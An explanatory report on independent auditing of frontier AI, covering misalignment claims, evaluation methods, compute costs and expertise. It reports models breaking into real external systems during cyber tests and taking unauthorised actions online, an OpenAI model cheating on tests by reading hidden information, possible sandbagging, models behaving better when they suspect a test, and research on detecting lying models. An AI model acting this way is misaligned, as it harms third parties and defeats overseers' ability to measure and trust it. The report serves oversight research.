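# Independent Public Capacity to Audit Frontier AI: Expertise, Computing Power and the Companies That Hold Both

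## What does it mean to check an AI company's claims independently?

In frontier AI auditing, people outside an AI company check what it says about the safety of its frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The companies test their own models and publish some of the results. Outside checking has also developed, mostly through voluntary agreements. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) counted fifteen AI companies that had signed White House commitments calling for outside testing. By then, Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce for neutral risk assessments. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed another voluntary White House document, pledging to work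 with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

### One claim and what it rests on

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and stated that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remained low. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The statement is one sentence in the model's *System Card* (2026), the document that describes the company's tests of the model. The supporting argument is in a separate document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August.

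That argument has eight parts. A reader must accept that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about does little expected harm. The reader must also accept that severe, unnoticed misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that unnoticed misalignment appearing only in particular contexts has a low expected harm. Two more parts concern safeguards, which Anthropic judges likely to mitigate a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to mitigate one from the pervasive unknown kind. The last two are that the risk from someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low, and that Anthropic's staff have thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

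Someone with an ordinary Claude account can test very little of this. Several parts concern how Anthropic trained its models and how it monitors their use inside the company, and the evidence for those parts is on Anthropic's computers.

The rating has also changed. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". By 1 September 2026, the rating in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was low "rather than very low". The company attributed the change to uncertainty following incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such cases. In August, while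 assembling material for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, they came across a batch of transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth case in it, from January. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

So a record relevant to the claim was in the company's files for about seven months, and it came to light because an outsider was about to read those files. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it makes it hard to argue that a careful in-house search is enough.

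### From task to conclusion

A claim like Anthropic's rests on evaluations, which are tests that measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Suppose an assessor (any outside person or body that does this work) wants to know how well a model can hack. She writes a task, such as getting hold of a file on a simulated company network. She runs the model on the task, usually many times, and keeps a transcript of everything it wrote and did. Models read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a word fragment. Every token takes compute, the processing capacity that assessors count in chip time, operations or cost, so tests in which a model works for hours use a lot of it. Next she scores the transcripts. A short program can check whether the model got the file, but if the task was to give safe advice about a drug dose, an expert or a second model has to judge the answer. Finally, she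 draws a conclusion from the scores.

Any of these steps can go wrong. In the four Anthropic incidents, the error was in the run. A misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access.

A low score is also ambiguous because the model may lack the ability or the assessor may have failed to bring it out. Elicitation means trying different instructions, tools and numbers of attempts to get a model to show its best or worst performance. Two competent teams can get quite different scores from the same model. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reported Anthropic's warning that models could also "sandbag", or underperform on purpose during a test.

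If a model behaves well in all *n* independent runs of a scenario, the assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behaviour in that scenario is below roughly 3/*n*. A thousand clean runs therefore rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean runs, and the result still covers only that scenario. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats evaluations as experiments and asks what the testers measured in each one and which claims the measurement supports. Anthropic acknowledges much the same in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026): "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

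An assessor's access determines what she can measure. Black-box access shows her only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also shows her its internal workings. The difference matters a good deal for one current worry, that models behave better when they suspect a test. A model may write down its suspicion, where anyone can read it, or the suspicion may appear only in its internal states. Anthropic examined those states in transcripts of its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, suspicion of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and complains that the company says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The complaint seems fair, and an outsider with black-box access cannot supply the missing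 numbers.

### Three jobs that go by the name of checking

The simplest check is to repeat a company's test, or run a similar one, and compare the scores. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own measurement of the model's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete) alongside the company's documents. Repeating a test catches mistakes and flattering scores, provided the assessor has the right model. thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Repeating a test also cannot show that the company chose the wrong test.

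An audit is a structured check of a company's claims, systems or practices against evidence and a stated standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have deep access to non-public information and to look at the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

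An auditor's judgment of a company's practices can differ from its judgment of the risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. An auditor can only make such a finding if the standard is clear enough for a company to fail it. On biological weapons, thezvi asks what higher number would have triggered the company's next threshold, and calls such assessments "a function of vibes".

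The opening claim about misalignment got a lighter check than either of these. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method and affirmed that the risk was low. Such expert criticism of an argument is useful, but the reviewers had to take the underlying evidence largely as Anthropic presented it.

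The remaining job is to investigate questions that the company never asked. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish verifying a developer's claims from uncovering new information. They argue that the second is necessary because the space of possible model behaviour is too large for any developer to search, however earnest, and because developers may have incentives to keep "blinders on". They draw an analogy with tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, though this is not evidence about AI firms. Among other things, they want outsiders to study a model's impact on the world, such as lost jobs or disinformation. This often requires an outcome study, which is research on what happens to people or institutions that use or are affected by an AI system. For example, an assessor could confirm all eight parts of Anthropic's misalignment argument without learning anything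 about whether some users become addicted to a chatbot.

### Who does the work

Company teams do much of the testing. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the in-house evaluation frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Private and nonprofit assessors include METR, the biology specialists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, some of whose staff now work inside a company as embedded evaluators with access to some of its systems. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

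Public evaluation institutions are publicly funded bodies that test models or investigate their effects. The main examples are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI designs its own tests. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access by design, took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges the incident. Academics study models and the methods of testing them, and can take up questions that no company or agency has asked.

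### Independence as three conditions

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats three conditions as necessary for independent assessment, so being outside the company is not enough. Assessors must be free to choose their methods, judge the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. They must be able to run and repeat tests, which takes compute, model access, data and tools. They also need lasting funding and agreements so that they can test later models too.

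An assessor can meet one condition and fail another. SecureBio published a frank account of its pre-release test of OpenAI's Astra model, so it was evidently free to speak publicly. But it got four business days for the test instead of the agreed five, and it cut the scope of its work. NPR reports that, under the voluntary AEF-1 standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

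In METR's recent work at Anthropic, four researchers had 11 weeks with internal data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that they had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". But he also accepted that heavy redactions make it harder for others to check the work, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that such access is at the discretion of company policy, so there was little assurance that it would continue.

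Public bodies can be in the same position. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, and its staff are co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model, though they note that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. Across twelve African evaluation projects, they report that teams who designed an evaluation without controlling its infrastructure achieved only partial independence. This result partly follows from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and sustain tests. The cases are still useful because they show that being credited on a report does not necessarily mean having controlled the test.

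### An early list of requirements

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues set out a wider list called ASPIRE, which stands for access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise. Access included versions of a model from before its final safety training and the ability to train the model further. A searching attitude meant actively looking for unknown problems, because a company can tune a product to a fixed test, as Volkswagen did with emissions. They thought outside assessors might resemble scientists more than auditors. Proportionality meant more scrutiny for riskier models. Expertise had to come from many fields, including some, such as countering biological weapons, in which only a few people in government are expert.

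They argued that an assessment is independent only if the developer gives up some control over who the assessors are and who pays them, which questions and methods they use, what they can see, and what happens to the results. They observed that whoever grants access can in effect veto the whole assessment. They also recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before a frontier model is released. Practice in 2026 has fallen far short of that. SecureBio, for example, had four days with Astra.

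Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to make sure that assessors had enough compute, for example by giving them free credits to use the model, but Adan and colleagues count such credits as only partial control, since a provider can withdraw them. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR accepts no payment from AI companies but does receive access and tokens from them. METR has disclosed that this arrangement encourages a cordial relationship. An assessor may be unable to run a test without credits, but accepting them makes it depend on the company under test for part of its capacity. The central problem is that the same firms supply the claims and most of the means of checking them. Anthropic, for example, wrote the claim that misalignment risk is low, holds the models and the transcripts, and decides which outsiders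 may see them.

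## How much computing power does it take to assess a frontier model?

An assessor who doesn't want to depend on a company's free credits has to buy her own tokens. When a model works through a set of tasks, her bill comes to roughly:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token × test settings

The last term is the number of settings in which she runs the test, such as with and without internet access for the model. Suppose she has 200 tasks and one setting, and gives the model 5 attempts at each task with 2 million tokens per attempt. That makes 2 billion tokens, which cost $20,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. With ten times as many tokens per attempt, the same test costs $200,000. Adding a second setting doubles either figure.

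Prices vary widely between models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 and $0.40. For long agent runs, in which a model acts over many steps, $10 per million is probably too high. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports an average cost of around $10 per run and a maximum below $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. A run that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost less than $1.20 per million. Much of the gap may arise because an agent sends most of its transcript back to the model at every step, and providers usually discount repeated input. At $1.20 per million, the $20,000 test would cost $2,400.

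### Looking for rare behaviour

By the 3/*n* rule, an assessor needs about 3,000 runs of one scenario to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behavior that occurs once in every 1,000 runs. At 2 million tokens and $20 per run, that costs $60,000. Testing all 200 tasks this way would cost $12 million.

A single sighting is also too little to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. The relative error of a count of *k* rare events is about 1/√*k*, so she would need ten sightings to know the rate to within roughly a third. That would take about 10,000 runs and cost about $200,000.

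These sums assume that the behaviour only appears in long runs. If a scenario of 10,000 tokens is enough to provoke it, each run costs ten cents and 3,000 runs cost $300. Much of the skill in looking for rare behaviour is finding a short scenario that still provokes it. A company has another advantage because its own work produces transcripts in bulk. Anthropic could search about 481 million transcripts for break-ins like the ones it had already found, and no outsider could buy runs on that scale.

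### What a small token budget hides

Assessors often save money by capping the tokens a model can use on each attempt. In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* warned that low caps can make models, especially the newest ones, look less capable than they are. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiments behind the warning.

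The researchers gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Two benchmarks covered software engineering, and the others covered mathematics, medicine and expert-level academic questions. Each attempt had a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When a transcript grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the system told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. Each model made five attempts per task under each condition, for a total of nearly 24,000 attempts across all models. If every attempt had reached its limit, the total would have been about 329 billion tokens, but most ended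 early because the model had succeeded or begun to repeat itself.

McFadyen and colleagues added earlier data from UK AISI's own hacking tests to these results. The tests consisted of 71 short tasks, capped at 50 million tokens, and The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack in 32 steps, capped at 100 million.

AISI measures hacking ability as a time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% success. Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimate for the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. Models solved around 8% of the short tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. The Last Ones would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

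Low token caps also make progress look slower than it is. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A government that relied on the lower cap would underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

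The likely reason is that longer tasks take more tokens. For 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a human would need. Tokens rose with human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, with a lot of scatter. As a rule of thumb, AISI says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human one minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. These round numbers imply a steeper rise than the exponent does, so both are only rough guides. Either way, a cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and in hacking these are often the ones that matter for safety.

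In the March study by AISI and the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. But the gains could still move a model across a danger threshold. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million.

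Outside hacking, the picture is more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared their highest budgets with the ones that evaluators typically publish:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Highest budget tested | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
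| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains vary widely between models, and the mathematics figure rests on only 12 problems. The briefing also mentions a rise of about 25% on the software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but that rise is measured from a lower starting budget. Evaluators who already use the larger budgets customary for software will find little more with this method.

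The high scores should also be read with care. An attempt counted as a success if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later abandoned that answer. In all the hacking runs, the model also received feedback on whether it had succeeded. This is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but much less so for someone asking for medical advice. Still, the case for large computing budgets seems strong for hacking. UK AISI keeps its tasks private, so outsiders can't rerun them exactly, but Irregular saw the same pattern on its own private tasks.

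### Stopping runs early

An assessor can save some of this money by not repeating runs whose outcome is already clear. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that prevents such repeats during a test. It keeps a running estimate of the model's performance, with an uncertainty interval, and ends a part of the test when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* sets out the statistical method, which pools information across tasks while allowing their difficulty to differ.

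In trials on public benchmarks, the tool saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the score estimates. Savings on that scale would cut the cost of the $20,000 test to between $600 and $8,600. That is optimistic for a test with only five attempts per task, since AISI expects smaller savings from lean designs. The tool also requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because a safety test may be meant to find a single rare success. It is therefore likely to save less for an assessor looking for a one-in-1,000 behaviour.

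A safety assessor could also use fewer tasks. Hugging Face reports that researchers have shrunk question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping the ranking of models nearly the same. For agent tests, the best comparable method achieves a reduction of 2 to 3.5 times. But the assessor needs to know whether a model can carry out an attack, and a ranking doesn't establish that.

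### Bills from 2025 and 2026

Judging by published costs, a well-funded nonprofit could probably afford a single broad test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per run. Hugging Face estimates that repeating each run eight times would raise this to about $320,000. Repetition matters because a single run can make an agent look much more reliable than it is. On one customer-service test, the success rate fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs.

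Some tests are expensive to run even once. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 for one agent. OpenAI built a version that skips running the code because many groups couldn't afford the full one.

Hugging Face argues that evaluation now costs enough to change who can do it. Its figures only partly support this. In 2022, running one model through HELM, a large question-and-answer benchmark, already cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees, so the top of the range has not obviously risen. The bigger changes are that agent results are noisier and the old shortcuts work less well. Spending more also doesn't reliably raise scores. On one web-browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%.

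Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

Four of the five models solved none of the problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, in a benchmark run that cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different set-ups. These brought the total to five problems solved and the cost of all attempts to over $220,000. Successful runs on the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, all above the original limit. Because the set-ups also varied, the larger budgets may not fully explain the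 additional solutions.

Failed attempts accounted for most of the cost. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. By that measure, Epoch AI paid about $44,000 per solved problem, counting each problem once, though one of the successful runs cost only $47. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for its compute budget in July 2026. A study like this one would use more than a third of that grant.

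Companies rarely publish such accounts. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that announcements of AI mathematical results often leave out the number of attempts and the compute used. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Without knowing how much compute OpenAI used, an outsider can't tell how much of the difference from Epoch AI's five came from a better model and how much from more compute.

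### Work that takes more than tokens

An assessor can buy tokens to question a model that someone else is running, but to run an open-weight model herself, she needs enough chip memory to hold its parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Holding it requires at least 13 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice two machines with eight chips each. At the $2.50 per chip-hour that Hugging Face assumes, 16 chips cost $40 an hour, or nearly $29,000 a month. Hosting firms sell access to many open-weight models by the token, which is cheaper for a short test, but running the model herself lets her keep the version constant, keep sensitive test material private and alter the model.

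Altering a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training of a finished model. UK AISI researchers examined open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered the training data as a safeguard. An October 2026 entry on the institute's *Blog* reports that the filtering was effective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Prompting the original models could not have revealed that weakness. Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters typically takes several times as much memory as running it.

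White-box work also needs the model's parameters, because the assessor has to record the model's internal states while it processes text. Recording them may add little to the cost of running an open-weight model, but whatever her budget, she can't do it with a closed model unless the company agrees.

The most expensive way to study a model is to repeat its training. To find out whether particular training data caused a behaviour, a researcher would ideally train the model twice, once with the data and once without. Hugging Face puts the training of frontier language models at $50 million to $100 million, so outsiders have to experiment on smaller models, which are imperfect substitutes. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute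 when it runs to match the larger one. The trade-off is worse on long, hard tasks, which a safety assessor is likely to care about.

### Can data or compute replace access?

If a company refuses access to a model's internals, an auditor might try to compensate with more queries or better analysis. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how far these can replace access. For three audit tasks, they trained a probe, a small neural network that uses what the auditor can see of a model to predict the property being audited.

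They varied three resources in combination: access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's output alone, to the scores or probabilities behind it, to its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. Data was the number of queries, and compute was the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices and compared the predictions with the known answers. They then connected the combinations that did equally well, like contour lines on a map, to see how much of one resource made up for a lack of another.

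| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a developer who reports the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies by a language model | 4 open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

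In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the outputs, which an auditor with black-box access can already see.

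For detecting a dishonest developer, by contrast, neither more queries nor larger probes made up for limited access. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the chance that they would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, probes stayed at about 0.5 regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data helped little.

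Lie detection was the task where more data came closest to replacing access to hidden layers. The language models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. On the same kind of score, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave 0.90, and 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92, so thirty times the data nearly made up for the missing layer. Using 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98. Further layers added 0.01 or less each, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The trade-off also depended on the model, and for Mistral's, more data could fully make up for the missing layers.

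The probes were much worse at recognising unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it wouldn't otherwise give, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data often lowered scores on unfamiliar lies slightly, and more access also lowered them for some kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. Auditors therefore shouldn't count on the 0.98 score when looking for lies that a model wasn't told to tell.

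Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit. The results support that, since a rule based on the fairness task would leave an auditor unable to deal with a dishonest developer. They are less useful for estimating how much of each resource a real audit would need. The published contour maps show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, and a real auditor couldn't identify that run without knowing the right answers. Two of the three tasks also used tiny classifiers with five input features.

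In the study by Goyal and colleagues, "compute" means the size of the probe used as a lie detector. The largest probe had 30,000 parameters. By the usual rules of thumb, passing one token through the 72-billion-parameter model takes about as much arithmetic as training that probe on 800,000 examples. The study's finding that more compute helped little doesn't conflict with UK AISI's finding that it helped a lot, because the first is about the auditor's analysis and the second is about how long the model under test may work. Goyal and colleagues did not test agents on long tasks, so an assessor can't tell from their results whether access would save her any of the $200,000.

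### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

Token prices are falling, and AISI expects this to make large test budgets affordable for more people. MIRI also notes that evaluations are getting cheaper to run. But falling prices are not the only factor affecting cost. If they were, the cost problem would disappear in a few years.

But the tasks are getting longer too. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold in a year. If tokens rise with human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, as in AISI's data, a task at the edge of what models can do takes between 3.5 and 5.9 times as many tokens each year. Token prices would have to fall by 71% to 83% a year to keep the cost of such a test level. The steeper trend at 50 million tokens would require an even faster fall. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens on solved tasks in four of six benchmarks,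 so the necessary price fall may be smaller.

Both trends can hold because they concern different tests. Repeating last year's test on a new model should get cheaper, but finding that model's limits may not, and an assessor needs to know those limits to judge whether the model is safe to release. In a software-rebuilding test by Epoch AI that UK AISI cites, one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't. Running 200 tasks five times each at that length would cost $1.2 million at $1.20 per million tokens and $10 million at $10 per million. AISI is working on ways to forecast such results from shorter, cheaper runs, but still lists the feasibility of this as an open question.

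## Why can so few people do this work?

An assessor who can pay for tokens still needs people who know how to use them. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, told Business Insider that the nonprofit was struggling to hire enough researchers even though it had raised substantial funding. METR had around 35 employees at the time, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, enough to pay 35 people its highest advertised salary, about $503,000, for four years.

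### What an assessor has to know

Testing a frontier model usually takes several skills at once. The last column of this table is a rough guide.

| Skill | What the assessor uses it for | Where she can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Bringing out a model's full abilities | Mostly by working with the newest models |
| Agent engineering | Building the software that lets a model use tools and work for hours | The basics at any software company, the rest with recent models |
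| Statistics | Deciding how many runs to buy and whether a difference is real | Anywhere |
| Security | Writing realistic hacking tasks and keeping the model inside the test | In the security industry, apart from containing the most capable models |
| Interpretability | Reading a model's internal states | On open-weight models, though closed ones may differ |
| Knowledge of a field | Judging answers about biology, medicine or jobs | In that field |

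A mistake in any of these can leave an assessor confident in a wrong answer. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR test in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. In other METR tests, an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated by accessing hidden information, so an assessor who trusted the scores would have overrated it.

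Security tests can require knowledge that is expensive to acquire. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

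Much of the remaining work is demanding but ordinary engineering. In March 2026 METR (2026) advertised for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience of cloud systems to help keep many thousands of isolated software environments running at once. Familiarity with AI safety was only a bonus. For its research posts, METR wanted people who knew from experience how frontier machine-learning projects succeed and fail. That experience is much harder to find outside frontier AI companies.

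Formal credentials seem to matter less. When TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled METR, Barnes was 26 and the three colleagues with her were also in their twenties. In an early hiring notice, METR reported that many of that year's research assistants had already become full-time researchers. So people can learn much of the job within months, provided they have good models to practise on and experienced colleagues.

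### What people learn inside the companies

Some of an assessor's knowledge is tacit, meaning it is learned through practice and hard to write down. METR's researchers jokingly called one part of it "model psychology", the attempt to see a task as a language model would. This kind of practice takes a lot of compute, which OpenAI's researchers have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices that may be well above OpenAI's own costs. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day. At that rate, Epoch AI's $600,000 compute grant would last one person 26 days.

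Outside testers often share a single rate-limited connection to a new model, as Axios found, and some now get days with it instead of the weeks they used to get. The companies also have unreleased models. Even an excellent tester may therefore know mainly how older models behave.

This lack of inside knowledge has led outsiders into errors. METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up Anthropic's research substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's technical staff, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After studying the internal data, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, within a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi is surprised that METR's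 team had not expected this, and points out that the companies had been saying much the same all along, but an assessor's job is to check such claims independently.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters erred in the opposite direction. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than forecasts built on METR's measurements implied. He writes that forecasters had been building models without real-world data. If thezvi and Naam are both right, outsiders underestimated how much AI was helping research at one company and overestimated how long a task it could handle in practice. Skilled people made both errors, and more skill alone wouldn't have given them the missing data.

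Letting one team inside does not spread the knowledge far either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, but other assessors may also need to learn the facts that would help a rival build a model. The METR researchers now know things about frontier research that they can't teach to anyone else in their field.

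### How compute and expertise reinforce each other

The shortage partly sustains itself. Companies with large computing budgets attract researchers, who learn to build and handle the newest models. People elsewhere fall behind, so assessors who want up-to-date knowledge have to recruit from the companies they assess.

The move out of universities is the best-measured part of this loop. A 2023 study in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, as summarised by MIT Sloan, found that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% did by 2020. It also found that companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006, and that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

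The 70% share is not unusual for engineering, since Ahmed and his co-authors expected it to pass the average for all engineering fields soon. But AI researchers who stayed at universities lost access to the largest models and to the means of building their own, whereas a civil engineer at a university can still inspect a bridge. According to beSpacific's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, Ahmed said that many of the researchers his team spoke to had dropped lines of work because they lacked both the compute and the engineers.

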